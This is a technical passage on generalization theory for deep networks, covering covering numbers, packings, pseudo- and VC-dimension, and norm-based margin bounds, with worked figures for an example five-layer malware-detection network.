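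However, the saving in metric entropy is tiny. For the detector's four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, dividing the covering number by (1,000!)⁴ saves about 34,000 bits out of 240 million, or 0.014%. Shen acknowledges that the improved bound still grows with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for very large networks.

### Counting only on the sample

All of these counts are for covers of the detector's behaviour on every possible input. The two-sample theorem needs only a cover of the lists of scores on 2n inputs, and the size of that cover can be bounded without using the number of parameters.

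Anthony and Bartlett clip every score to within γ of the decision threshold. The theorem uses a cover at scale γ/2. If the cover's members may lie outside the class, two values per input are enough, γ/2 above the threshold and γ/2 below it. The 2^(2n) combinations of these values over 2n inputs cover every possible list of clipped scores, so the metric entropy is at most 2n·ln 2, or about 1.39n nats.

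For 60,000 files, the cap of 1.39n on the metric entropy ln N is about 83,000, which is 2,000 times smaller than the weight-rounding count. But the theorem limits the gap to √(8(ln N + ln(2/δ))/n). When ln N is 1.39n, the sample size n cancels from the main term, so this limit is at least √(8 × 1.39) = 3.3 for every n. The limit can be below 1 only if ln N is less than n/8, which is 11 times smaller than the cap.

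The cap holds even for the class of all functions, for which uniform convergence fails. Any useful count of the cover on the sample therefore has to use some property of the network.

Rademacher complexity has the same limitation. If the class can produce every pattern of 0 and 1 losses on the sample, the function that correlates best with the random signs has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere. The complexity is then 1/2, which adds 1 to the bound on risk because the bound contains twice the complexity.

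### The pseudo-dimension

The pseudo-dimension, d, of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set of inputs if we can choose a threshold for each input so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class has its scores on the required sides of the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension resembles the fat-shattering dimension, but a score may lie arbitrarily close to its threshold. The ten-weight classifier has a pseudo-dimension of 10.

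Anthony and Bartlett prove that if all scores lie in an interval of length R, and n is at least d, then the covering number on n inputs in the sample infinity norm is less than

(e · n · R / (ε · d))^d,

where e is about 2.718. The sample size now appears inside the logarithm of the metric entropy, which is d·ln(enR/(εd)). Once n is well above d, the metric entropy grows much more slowly than n, and the complexity term shrinks as data accumulates.

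With fewer than d inputs, the class may be able to produce every pattern of high and low scores on them, and the formula does not apply. For the two-sample theorem, the condition is 2n ≥ d, and the metric entropy after clipping is at most d·ln(8en/d). Meeting this condition is not enough to make the bound useful, because the formula improves on the cap of 1.39n only once n reaches about three times d, and the limit on the gap falls below 1 only once n reaches about 57 times d. For the ten-weight classifier, the latter requires several hundred files.

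For deep networks, the available limits on d are very large. Ou and Bölcskei show that the fat-shattering dimension of a ReLU network with clipped outputs is at most a constant times W²L²·log₂(WL), but they do not give the constant's value. Their limit is the same for every clearance, however small, so it also applies to the pseudo-dimension. Without the constant, the expression is about 3 × 10⁸ for the five-layer detector. If the constant were 1, the engineer would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ files to obtain a bound below 1, compared with 83 million from rounding the weights. Even if d were only as large as the number of parameters, the engineer would need about 230 million files.

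The pseudo-dimension is more useful when the weights are unbounded. Such a class of networks has no finite cover in the domain infinity norm, because its scores can be arbitrarily large and rounding the weights to a grid leaves infinitely many networks, but its pseudo-dimension is still finite. Ou and Bölcskei use the fat-shattering dimension to show that, once the outputs are clipped to between −1 and 1, the metric entropy in root-mean-square distance is at most a constant times W²L²·log(WL)·log(1/ε). Their result holds for every distribution of inputs, including the uniform distribution over the training files.

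At a fixed scale, this is almost the same growth as for networks with limited weights. Depth and width both appear squared again, although the proof neither rounds weights nor follows errors through layers. Lin and Zhang consider parameter counts and the VC dimension ineffective for explaining why deep networks generalise, because both increase with the size of the network. The VC dimension is the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for functions with only two possible outputs. Lin and Zhang base their own bound on the sizes of the weights.

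## Whether the covering number is really that large

The 240 million bits counted for the five-layer detector come from one particular cover, and another cover might have far fewer members. A packing, which is a set of functions in the class that all lie more than 2ε apart, can rule this out. No function can be within ε of two members of the packing, so every cover at scale ε has at least as many members as the packing.

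### A packing for the five-layer detector

The detector's weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.01. The first 500 inputs can serve as switches and the other 500 as data, with only 500 units of the first hidden layer in use. Unit k has a weight of 1 on switch k, 0 on the other switches, a bias of −1, and any weights between 0 and 1 on the data inputs. Every unit in the second hidden layer adds up the outputs of these 500 units. All later weights are 1, so each of the last three layers of weights multiplies the total by 1,000.

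When switch k and data input j are 1 and every other input is 0, unit k outputs exactly its weight on data input j. The other units output 0 because, with their switches off, the bias cancels anything the data input can contribute. The score is a billion times that single weight, so changing the weight by slightly more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ moves the score by more than 0.02. Each of the 250,000 free weights therefore has about 5 × 10¹⁰ distinguishable values, which gives the packing a metric entropy of about 8.9 million bits.

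This is one twenty-seventh of the weight-rounding count, but it is still large enough to make the simple bound vacuous. With 60,000 training files, the last term is at least 7.2 for every cover in the domain infinity norm. Raising ε to 0.5 lowers this minimum only to 6.6, and the approximation term 2ε/γ then already equals 1 when γ = 1.

The packing relies on special inputs, though. On a typical input, all 500 units are active, and the score depends only on the sum of their weights for each data input. Many of these functions are therefore almost identical on average, so a small cover might still exist if distance is averaged over inputs.

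### The lower bound for large networks

Ou and Bölcskei rule out that possibility for networks whose width W and depth L are both at least 60. For weights up to B, with B at least 1, and ε below 1/2, they show that the metric entropy in bits is at least

c · W² · L · log₂((W+1)^L · B^L / ε).

Their upper bound is the same expression with 30 in place of c. The lower bound holds even for the average absolute difference over all inputs.

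The proof uses only networks that depend on just one of their inputs. It takes N + 1 equally spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1 and considers all functions that run in straight lines between those points and stay between −E and E. At least ⌈E/(4εN)⌉^N of these functions differ from one another by more than ε on average.

Half of the network's layers can produce all such functions for a number of points proportional to W²L, provided the functions are extremely flat. The remaining layers amplify them. Each layer can multiply the signal by roughly BW/2 by adding up many copies of it. The number of distinguishable heights at each point grows by the same factor with each layer, so each point contributes a number of bits proportional to L·log(BW). Multiplying by the number of points gives the same W²L²·log W growth as rounding the weights.

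For a network of width 1,000 and depth 60 with B = 1, the construction has 2,500 points. Amplification raises the permitted heights from about 10⁻³⁹ to about 10⁴².

The constant c is 1/(4 · 40² · 120²), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. For a network of width and depth 60 at ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.85 bits, which means only that a cover needs at least two members. For width 1,000 and the same depth, it gives 394 bits, while rounding the weights gives 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. If the true value were 394 bits, then with 60,000 files the last term of the simple bound would be about 0.05, and the bound would be informative.

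Most of this weakness comes from simplifications that Ou and Bölcskei made at the end of the proof for ease of exposition. An earlier line of the proof gives 329,000 bits for the same network and a last term of at least 1.4. The bound is then vacuous for every cover, although the true metric entropy could still be about 100,000 times smaller than the weight-rounding count.

Both packings describe the whole hypothesis class, including functions with heights of 10⁴² that nobody expects training to return.

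### Is the infinity norm to blame?

The domain infinity norm gives the largest covering numbers of any L^p distance, but switching to another L^p distance cannot change how the metric entropy grows with width and depth. The L^p distance is the p-th root of the average of |f − g|^p over all inputs. It is smallest at p = 1, where it equals the average absolute difference, and approaches the infinity norm as p grows without limit. Ou and Bölcskei's upper bound holds for the largest of these distances and their lower bound for the smallest, and the two bounds have the same form.

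The slopes of the functions explain why. Suppose two one-input networks have slopes of at most S, and their scores differ by h at some point. The difference shrinks by at most 2S per unit of input, so it takes a distance of at least h/(2S) to disappear, and the average difference is at least h²/(4S). A cover drawn from the class that is accurate to within h²/(4S) on average is therefore accurate to within h everywhere. This scale can be tiny, because S can be as large as about (WB)^L. But metric entropy depends on the logarithm of the scale, which already contains L·log(WB), so using the smaller scale roughly doubles the logarithm at most.

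This argument fails for functions that can jump, such as the sliding strip, whose domain covering number is infinite. It also doesn't apply to clipped scores on a finite sample, where the cap of 1.39n on the metric entropy still holds.

### A class that suffers from dimension

For some classes of functions, the covering number is enormous when the functions have many inputs. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. For the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions of d inputs between 0 and 1, the metric entropy (the logarithm of the covering number) in the infinity norm grows like (1/ε)^d.

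A packing shows where the power of d comes from. Dividing each axis into 40 parts cuts the input space into 40^d cells. Each cell gets a pyramid of slope 1 and height 1/80, pointing up or down. Two functions whose pyramids point in opposite directions in any cell differ by 0.025 at the tip, so at ε = 0.01 the metric entropy is at least 40^d bits. This lower bound is 40 bits with one input and about 4 billion bits with six. The six-input figure is 17 times the weight-rounding count for a detector with 1,000 inputs.

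For networks with bounded weights, the number of inputs matters only because the width must be at least the number of inputs. Halving ε multiplies the metric entropy of the Lipschitz class by 2^d, while a weight-rounding cover needs one more bit per parameter. Ou and Bölcskei state that, for functions of one input, the Lipschitz class has metric entropy of at least a constant times 1/ε in every L^p distance.

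Smoother functions have much smaller covers. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the classical estimate for analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near every point. For m inputs and functions of size at most M, the metric entropy grows like the (m+1)-th power of log(M/ε).

A second argument that networks need large covers uses the Lipschitz class. If every function in a class lies within ε of some network, then a cover of the networks at scale ε yields a cover of that class at scale 4ε with no more members. Networks with weights up to 1 can approximate every one-input 1-Lipschitz function to within a constant divided by W²L²·log W. At that scale the Lipschitz functions have metric entropy of at least a constant times W²L²·log W, so the networks must have at least as much. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*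 (2026) extends this to a general principle that the metric entropies of the target class and the network limit the accuracy of approximation, and that dimension affects accuracy only through these entropies.

In *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, Ma and Yang (2026) give an example in which high input dimension doesn't greatly increase the network size needed. Spectral Barron functions have limited high-frequency content, and a smoothness index s sets how strict the limit is. Ma and Yang approximate these functions to within ε using about ε^(−2d/(d+2s)) nonzero parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The magnitude of the exponent stays below 2 for any number of inputs d. They also use metric entropy to show that networks of similar depth and weight size can't do much better.

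### Symmetry and smaller classes

Removing duplicate weight settings barely shrinks the cover. Shen's correction for reordered hidden units keeps only networks whose biases are in descending order within each hidden layer. As calculated earlier, this saves 34,000 of the detector's 240 million bits.

ReLU networks have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Shen describes this symmetry but does not use it in the bound, because it depends on the activation function. As a rough estimate, it makes one parameter redundant for each of the detector's 4,000 hidden units. At 60 bits per parameter, that saves 240,000 bits, or 0.1%.

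No symmetry can reduce the count below the 8.9 million bits of the detector's packing, because the packing contains distinct functions, and weight settings that compute the same function are counted only once.

Removing weights has a larger effect. For networks with at most s nonzero parameters, Ou and Bölcskei replace the factor W²L in their upper bound with s whenever s is smaller. Their lower bound has the same factor but a slightly smaller logarithm, because it replaces W with roughly √(s/L) when that is smaller. The saving is therefore nearly proportional to the number of weights removed. However, the lower bound requires s to be at least a constant times d²L. With 1,000 inputs and 60 layers, d²L is 60 million, which is about the number of parameters in the full network of width 1,000, so the result is mainly relevant to networks with far fewer inputs than units per layer.

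For networks with rounded weights, Ou and Bölcskei prove a matching lower bound once W and L exceed an unspecified constant. With 32-bit weights and a width of 1,000, rounding starts to matter at a scale far above any useful ε, even for a few layers. The metric entropy is then proportional to the number of bits needed to store the weights, so rounding does not make most of the stored networks compute nearly the same function.

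Another idea is to build the cover from smaller networks. If every network of width W and depth L could be closely approximated by a smaller one, the smaller class would need comparable metric entropy. Ou and Bölcskei show that cutting the number of weights by more than a constant factor would require the limit on their magnitude to grow exponentially.

### Counting labels instead of scores

A large metric entropy does not prove that a class generalises badly. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, construct classes of steep, narrow bumps that have small Rademacher complexity and arbitrarily large metric entropy. The bumps add little to how well the class can correlate with random signs on a finite sample, but a cover over the whole domain must account for all of them. A stronger test is whether a class can produce every possible labelling of the sample.

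A class's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. If this dimension is at least 2n, and the weights can be scaled up so that every label has a margin of at least γ, then the clipped scores on some list of 2n inputs reach the cap of 1.39n. The two-sample theorem then gives a limit of at least 3.3, whichever cover is used.

Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian determine the VC dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). For P parameters in L layers, this dimension lies between c·P·L·log(P/L) and C·P·L·log P, where c and C are constants unrelated to the c in Ou and Bölcskei's bound. The upper bound extends to scores by a standard argument, explained in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022). Adding the threshold as an extra input turns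 a question about scores into one about labels, so the pseudo-dimension is at most the VC dimension of a slightly larger network.

The detector has 4,005,001 parameters and five layers, so P·L·ln(P/L) is about 2.7 × 10⁸. The lower limit therefore exceeds 2n = 120,000 unless c is below about 1/2,300. The limit applies to the best arrangement of that many parameters, with weights of any size, so it may not hold for the detector's own layout.

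The VC dimension also concerns the most favourable list of inputs, and real files or images might be much harder to label arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from a few examples at a time. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly with the same training settings as before. When only some of the labels were random, the error on new images rose with their share, approaching the 90% error of random guessing. The researchers also tried random labels on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, without tuning the settings, and thought that tuning them would probably produce a perfect fit there too.

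If a class can fit almost any labelling of the training inputs with a clear margin, the Rademacher bound is also vacuous on those inputs. This follows without using covering numbers, so a better cover would not change it.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that random labels undermine the objection that the whole class is irrelevant because training reaches only a small, simple part of it. If the functions that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training error and true error would have to be small. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would be high as well, but it is almost zero. The functions that training returns for correct labels may still be simple, but a class fixed before anyone sees the labels must also include those that training would return for random ones.

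### What happens when the weights must share a budget

The detector's weight limit applies to each weight separately, so a unit with 1,000 inputs can multiply a signal by 1,000. Nakhleh and Nowak study networks of any width, even infinite. The first-layer weights come from a fixed bounded set, and in later layers the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most 1.

They show that the metric entropy of ReLU networks of this kind, in root-mean-square distance, is at most a constant times (L + log d)/ε², which does not include the number of units or weights. With L = 5, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 119,000 nats before the constant, compared with 167 million from rounding the detector's weights. Doubling the depth to ten layers raises it by about 40% but quadruples the weight-rounding count.

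The limit removes the amplification that Ou and Bölcskei's packing depends on. The packing consists of functions of one input, and Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for such functions, extra ReLU layers enlarge the class by at most a fixed factor, regardless of how many are added. They attribute several commonly cited advantages of depth to repeated rescaling across layers.

The known upper bounds for this class depend on the choice of distance. For every p above 2, including the infinity norm, the bound has an extra factor that grows like d²·log²(1/ε). For the same example, this raises the expression to about 10¹³ nats, which is worse than the bound from counting weights. The true covering number may not increase that much in the infinity norm, because the best lower bound grows like ε^(−2d/(d+3)) for every p from 2 upwards. For 1,000 inputs this is close to 1/ε², but its constant may depend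 on d. Nakhleh and Nowak describe closing the gap between the upper and lower bounds as an open problem.

Restricting the class also excludes some networks. If all the detector's weights after the first layer equal 1, those layers can together amplify their input by a factor of 10¹², and covering such networks at ε = 0.01 is like covering the restricted class at a scale of 10⁻¹⁴. The bound grows like 1/ε², so at that scale it is far larger than the weight-rounding count. The bound can improve on that count only for networks whose weights are small enough to limit this amplification.

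## Bounds that use weight sizes instead of weight counts

A bound can ignore the number of weights only if something else limits how far the layers amplify a signal. Nakhleh and Nowak limit amplification in advance by setting a limit for each unit. A more common approach is to train the network first and then compare the amplification its weights allow with the margins it achieves. The comparison is necessary because neither quantity means much alone, since doubling every weight in the last layer doubles all the margins without changing any predicted label.

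Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the standard result of this kind in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). They cover the network's outputs on the training sample. The size of their cover depends on the sizes of the weights, and the width appears only inside a logarithm.

### Three sizes of a weight matrix

Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. The bounds use three norms:

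- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights.
- The (2,1)-norm is the sum of the lengths of the rows, where a row's length is the square root of its sum of squares.

For the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), the spectral norm is 6.71, the Frobenius norm is 7.07 and the (2,1)-norm is 10. For a matrix with m rows, the (2,1)-norm is at most √m times the Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows have the same Euclidean norm.

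### Covering one layer by sampling

The cover of a single layer comes from an argument that Gilles Pisier published in 1980 and credited to Bernard Maurey. Suppose a score w·x has 1,000 weights whose absolute values add up to 1, and every input lies between −1 and 1. We draw 100 inputs at random, with replacement, choosing each with probability equal to the absolute value of its weight. We then flip the sign of those with negative weights and take the average.

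The expected value of this average is w·x, and its root-mean-square error on the sample is at most 1/√100 = 0.1. At least one draw must have an error no larger than this, so the averages of 100 signed inputs form a cover at scale 0.1. There are 2,000 signed inputs and therefore at most 2,000^100 averages, which gives a metric entropy of 760 nats. Rounding the weights to a grid would give about 9,200 nats. With a million weights instead of 1,000, sampling would still give only about 1,450 nats.

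Sampling does badly at fine scales. At ε = 0.01 it needs 10,000 draws and 76,000 nats, while the grid needs 11,500 nats. The metric entropy grows like 1/ε² with sampling and like ln(1/ε) with rounding.

To cover a whole layer with d inputs and m units, Bartlett and colleagues draw from the 2dm signed pairs of an input and a unit. Let b be the layer's (2,1)-norm, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all n inputs. The metric entropy is then at most

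⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ · ln(2dm),

where ε is now the square root of the summed squared differences, or √n times the root-mean-square distance. The same argument with the Frobenius norm in place of b would add a factor of m.

### Passing the cover through the layers

The cover of the first layer is a finite set of possible outputs on the sample. For each of these outputs, the proof builds a cover of everything the second layer could compute from it, and it continues this way to the last layer. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their metric entropies add.

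Each later layer can multiply an error of εᵢ made in layer i by up to that layer's spectral norm. ReLU and non-overlapping max pooling do not increase the error. The spectral norms of the earlier layers limit the size of the vectors entering layer i, and larger vectors require more draws. The number of draws for one layer therefore depends on the spectral norms of all the others.

The remaining choice is how much of the total error ε to allow each layer. With L identical layers, each gets ε/L, which multiplies its number of draws by L². Adding up L such layers gives a factor of L³. If the layers differ, the best share for layer i is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), where sᵢ is its spectral norm. For a network whose widest layer has W units, the metric entropy is at most

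(‖X‖² · ln(2W²) / ε²) · (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L)² · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³.

In this bound, the number of weights is inside the logarithm and the squared amplification is outside it, the reverse of their positions with a weight-rounding cover.

Dudley's integral, stopped at a smallest scale, turns this into a bound that depends on the spectral complexity

R = (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

With probability at least 1−δ, the error rate is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus 8/n and a confidence term, plus

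72 · ln(2W) · ln(n) · ‖X‖R / (γn).

### Five layers of a thousand units

Suppose a network without biases sorts files into 1,000 malware families. It has five layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, each with spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 20. All rows have the same length, about 0.632, so each layer's (2,1)-norm is 632, the largest possible for that Frobenius norm. Every input has length 10, the margin γ is 10, and n is 60,000.

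The product of the spectral norms is 2⁵ = 32. Each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 316, so the second factor of R is 5^1.5 × 316, or about 3,540, and R is about 113,000. With ‖X‖ = 10 × √60,000 = 2,449, ‖X‖R/(γn) is about 460.

Constants and logarithms multiply this figure by another 6,000. The full term is then about 2.8 million, so the bound is vacuous. The constants contribute a factor of 72, which is the product of 2 for doubling the Rademacher complexity, 12 from Dudley's integral, 2 because a margin can change twice as fast as a score, and 1.5 from the choice of smallest scale. Even without the constants and logarithms, the engineer would need 13 billion files to bring the term down to 1.

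At this depth the second factor of R matters far more than the product of spectral norms, and most of it is due to width. The formula has no explicit factor of W outside the logarithm, but when a Frobenius norm of 20 is spread evenly over 1,000 rows, the (2,1)-norm is √1,000 times the Frobenius norm. An uneven spread reduces the (2,1)-norm only a little, because no row can be longer than the spectral norm. The (2,1)-norm is therefore at least 200, and the 460 cannot fall below 146.

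As the network gets deeper, the product takes over:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Second factor | Term before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,540 | 460 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 18,400 | 2.5 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 28,300 | 120 million |

The table keeps the margin at 10. If each extra layer really doubled the scores, it would also double the margins, and the term would grow only like L^1.5. The exponential growth therefore measures how much more stretching the weights permit than the training files undergo.

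Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of a class limited only by its product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that product. Their proof uses networks that carry a linear function unchanged through their later layers. This lower bound lacks the second factor of R, so we do not know whether a better proof could remove some of the 3,540.

### What if nobody fixed the norms in advance?

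The figure of 2.8 million assumes that the engineer set limits of 2 and 632 before seeing the data, but the norms are usually known only after training. Bartlett and colleagues handle this by splitting δ among cells that together contain all possible combinations of norms, margins and data sizes, the same method used when γ is chosen after training.

This doubles the constant and adds 1/L to every norm in the formula. In the example, each spectral norm goes from 2 to 2.2, and the term rises from 2.8 million to 8.1 million. The confidence term also gains some logarithms.

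The engineer can also compute each (2,1)-norm on the difference between the weights and a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the random weights from which training started. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix as the reference. The spectral norms are still computed on the full weights. If the rows of the five matrices had moved by a combined distance of less than 1.37 per matrix, the 460 would fall below 1. That distance averages 0.0014 per unit, or about 0.2% of the length of the unit's incoming weight vector.

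Outside this range, a bound that counts weights can be smaller. Ledent and colleagues describe a bound by Long and Sedghi that keeps the number of parameters, P, but moves the product of spectral norms into a logarithm. It grows like √(P·(s₁ + ⋯ + s_L − ln γ)/n), which is about 25 in the example, before its constant. The same comparison shows the advantage of a bound based on weight sizes, which falls almost to zero as the weights approach their starting values, while a parameter count stays the same.

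### Changing the norm, the distance or the margin

Later and parallel work changes individual parts of this argument. In *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, Wei and Ma (2021) redefine the margin. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (October 2025) uses the rank of the weight matrices. The table omits constants and logarithms, and r is the rank.

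| Bound | Depth | Width | Number of labels | When to set the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Product of spectral norms; L^1.5 for equal layers | Up to √W, through the (2,1)-norm | Up to proportional, through the last (2,1)-norm | In advance, or after training at extra cost |
| Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir | Product of Frobenius norms; √L | Only through the norms | One score only | In advance |
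| Total path weight | Path weight; √L | Only through the path weight | One score only | In advance |
| Ledent and colleagues | Spectral norms of later layers | Up to √W; each filter counts once | Up to a square root | After training; in advance for the two-layer version |
| Wei and Ma | Sum over layers, divided by the all-layer margin | Up to √W | Only through W | After training |
| *Rank-sparse Neural Networks* | L, and an adjustable power of the spectral product | √(Wr) | Through the last layer's width | After training |

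### Products of Frobenius norms

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir bound the Rademacher complexity without using covers. They remove one layer at a time, and each layer contributes its Frobenius norm. Ledent and colleagues report that the resulting bound grows like √(L/n) times the product of the Frobenius norms, with no separate factor for width. It applies to networks with a single output.

The Frobenius norm adds up a matrix's stretching in every direction, although no vector can be stretched fully in all of them. If a matrix has rank r and stretches r directions by a factor of 1, its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is √r. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* points out that with L such layers, the number of examples needed grows like r^L. For five full-rank layers of width 1,000, r^L is 10¹⁵, even though the network does not amplify its input.

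With the malware network's norms and a single score, the Frobenius bound is about 29,000 before constants, compared with 460. The Frobenius bound becomes the smaller of the two if the Frobenius norm is less than about 3.5 times the spectral norm in each of the five layers, because then only a few directions contribute.

### Sampling whole paths

We can also apply Maurey's argument by sampling paths instead of weights. In a network without ReLU, the score is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input times the product of its weights. Let V be the sum of the absolute values of these products. Suppose we draw k paths at random, with probability proportional to the absolute values of their products, and average their inputs, each given the sign of its path's product. Multiplying this average by V approximates the score to within V/√k when inputs are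 between −1 and 1. An error of ε therefore takes (V/ε)² paths, and specifying each path takes about L·ln W nats, so the metric entropy is roughly (V/ε)²·L·ln W.

ReLU complicates this because each unit applies it to the sum of its incoming paths. However, rescaling the ReLU units from the first layer upwards makes the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1 and leaves a factor of V at the output, without changing the function. Nakhleh and Nowak's result then applies and bounds the metric entropy by a constant times V²(L + ln d)/ε² for d inputs between −1 and 1.

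V is very sensitive to how many connections the network uses. Suppose each unit of the malware network has 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.02. Their absolute values add up to 20, so V is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, for each score. With the input's length of 10 spread evenly over its entries, the complexity term is about 1,400. If each unit instead has 40 incoming weights of size 0.1 and the rest are zero, the Frobenius and (2,1)-norms do not change, but V drops to 4⁵ = 1,024 and the complexity term to 0.46. Both complexity figures leave out the constant and the logarithm from chaining, and including them could easily make the second bound vacuous too.

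### Convolutional layers

The (2,1)-norm treats a convolutional layer badly, because it counts a filter that slides over 900 positions 900 times.

Ledent and colleagues count each filter once by covering the outputs in the sample infinity norm. They start from a 2002 theorem by Tong Zhang about scores w·x on n inputs, with weights of length at most a and inputs of length at most b. The theorem bounds the metric entropy by 36a²b²/ε² times a logarithm that includes n. They then treat every combination of a training example, an image patch and an output channel as a separate input, so the 900 positions only increase n, which is inside the logarithm.

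If pooling reduces the 900 positions to 225, the factor for this layer falls from 900 to √225 = 15. The bound also uses the length of the largest single patch instead of the length of the whole input. For patches of equal length that do not overlap, this can reduce the bound by another factor of up to 30. The spectral norms of later layers remain in the bound, so it can still grow exponentially with depth.

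Their version for fully connected networks gives about 570 in the example, which is no better than the 460, because the extra factor of L in front outweighs the saving in the last layer.

If the last layer's Frobenius norm stays constant as labels are added, the bound of Ledent and colleagues grows only logarithmically with the number of labels, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues grows with its square root. Ledent and colleagues argue that no bound can improve on this without a worse dependence on n, the number of training examples, because it would give good guarantees to classifiers trained on fewer examples than there are labels.

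### The all-layer margin

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case stretching of the layers. Wei and Ma come close to this by disturbing every layer at once. They add to each layer's output a disturbance δᵢ multiplied by the length of the layer's input vector. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + ⋯) among disturbances that make the network misclassify it. For a linear classifier on inputs of length 1, this equals the ordinary margin.

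The definition removes the spectral norms from the covering argument. Suppose we replace layer i with a stand-in whose output differs by at most εᵢ for each unit of input length. A disturbance of size εᵢ after that layer can reproduce the difference exactly, and later layers then receive the same vector as before. Swapping all the layers therefore changes m by at most √(Σεᵢ²), however much the later layers stretch. If each layer's metric entropy is Cᵢ²/ε², the metric entropy of the all-layer margins is (ΣCᵢ)²/ε². For a network that classifies every training example correctly, the error rate is at most about

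(ΣCᵢ/√n) · √(average of 1/m² over the training examples),

times a squared logarithm of n.

The stretching now affects the bound through m, which is smaller when the network amplifies disturbances. To a first approximation, a disturbance in layer i changes the score by the product of the disturbance's size, the length of the vector entering the layer, and the stretching of the layers after it. If the malware network stretched every input as much as its norms allow, the product of the last two factors would be 160 for each layer. With an ordinary margin of 10, m would then be 10/(160√5), or 0.028. Taking 632 for each Cᵢ gives a term of about 460, the same as before.

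But if the vectors inside the network keep a length of 10 on the training files, and the remaining layers stretch small changes by a factor of at most 2, then m is 0.22 and the term falls to 58. The bound is still vacuous, but the improvement comes entirely from measuring how the network behaves on the data.

Computing such a bound rigorously is harder. The first approximation is reliable only if the stretching doesn't change abruptly near the example, so Wei and Ma's explicit formula requires smooth activation functions and includes extra terms to account for changes in the stretching. They state a version for ReLU networks directly in terms of m, which they consider difficult to compute exactly. An engineer could search for a small disturbance that causes a mistake, but finding one gives only an upper limit on m, and the bound requires a guaranteed lower limit.

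Another version of the bound shrinks faster than 1/√n when every training example has a large all-layer margin. Wei and Ma extend the definition to altered inputs by taking the smallest all-layer margin over the permitted alterations.

### Low-rank layers

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* starts from evidence that training deep networks tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. A W × W matrix of rank r has about 2Wr free parameters instead of W², so the cover can be smaller.

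Weight matrices in practice rarely have exactly low rank, so the bound uses the Schatten p quasi-norm. Its p-th power is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its separate directions. As p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value counts as 1 and the sum becomes the rank. At p = 2, the sum is the squared Frobenius norm. Inside the bound's square root, the product of spectral norms has exponent 2p/(p+2), so it disappears at p = 0 and has exponent 1 at p = 2. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so the engineer can choose a different p for each layer after training.

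At small p, the number of examples needed grows like WrL². The malware network's matrices have a Frobenius norm of 20 and singular values of at most 2, so their rank must be at least 100. At rank 100, WrL² is 2.5 million, and with 60,000 files the complexity term is about 6.5 before constants and logarithms. At full rank the term is about 20, close to the result of counting parameters.

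## Testing a bound against measured error

An engineer can test a bound for a trained network in three ways. The bound should be lower than the error of a trivial classifier, it should fall as the training set grows, and it should be lower for networks that make fewer mistakes on new data. A bound can pass one test and fail another. For example, weight-rounding gives the five-layer detector a complexity term of 37, which is useless as a limit on error, but the term shrinks like 1/√n.

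### How many examples would make the bound informative?

The weakest version of the first test requires only that the bound be below 1 (100%). Random guessing among ten equally common labels has an error of 90%, so a bound of 95% doesn't show that a network is better than guessing. If only 1% of files are malicious, a detector that calls every file harmless has an error of 1%, so even a bound of 5% doesn't show that a trained detector is any better.

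In *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) measure how far a bound is above 1 by the number of examples needed to bring it down to 1. They imagine copying the training set until the complexity term plus the average training loss is at most 1, and report the total number of examples, n. Copying keeps the weights and the training loss fixed, so only n changes.

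In his master's thesis, *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions*, Fathollah Pour (2022) explains how to calculate this count from a cover. He uses a simplified form of chaining, in which the complexity term is 8ε + 12√(ln N/n). With a training loss of 0 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls to 1 when n is 3,600 times ln N.

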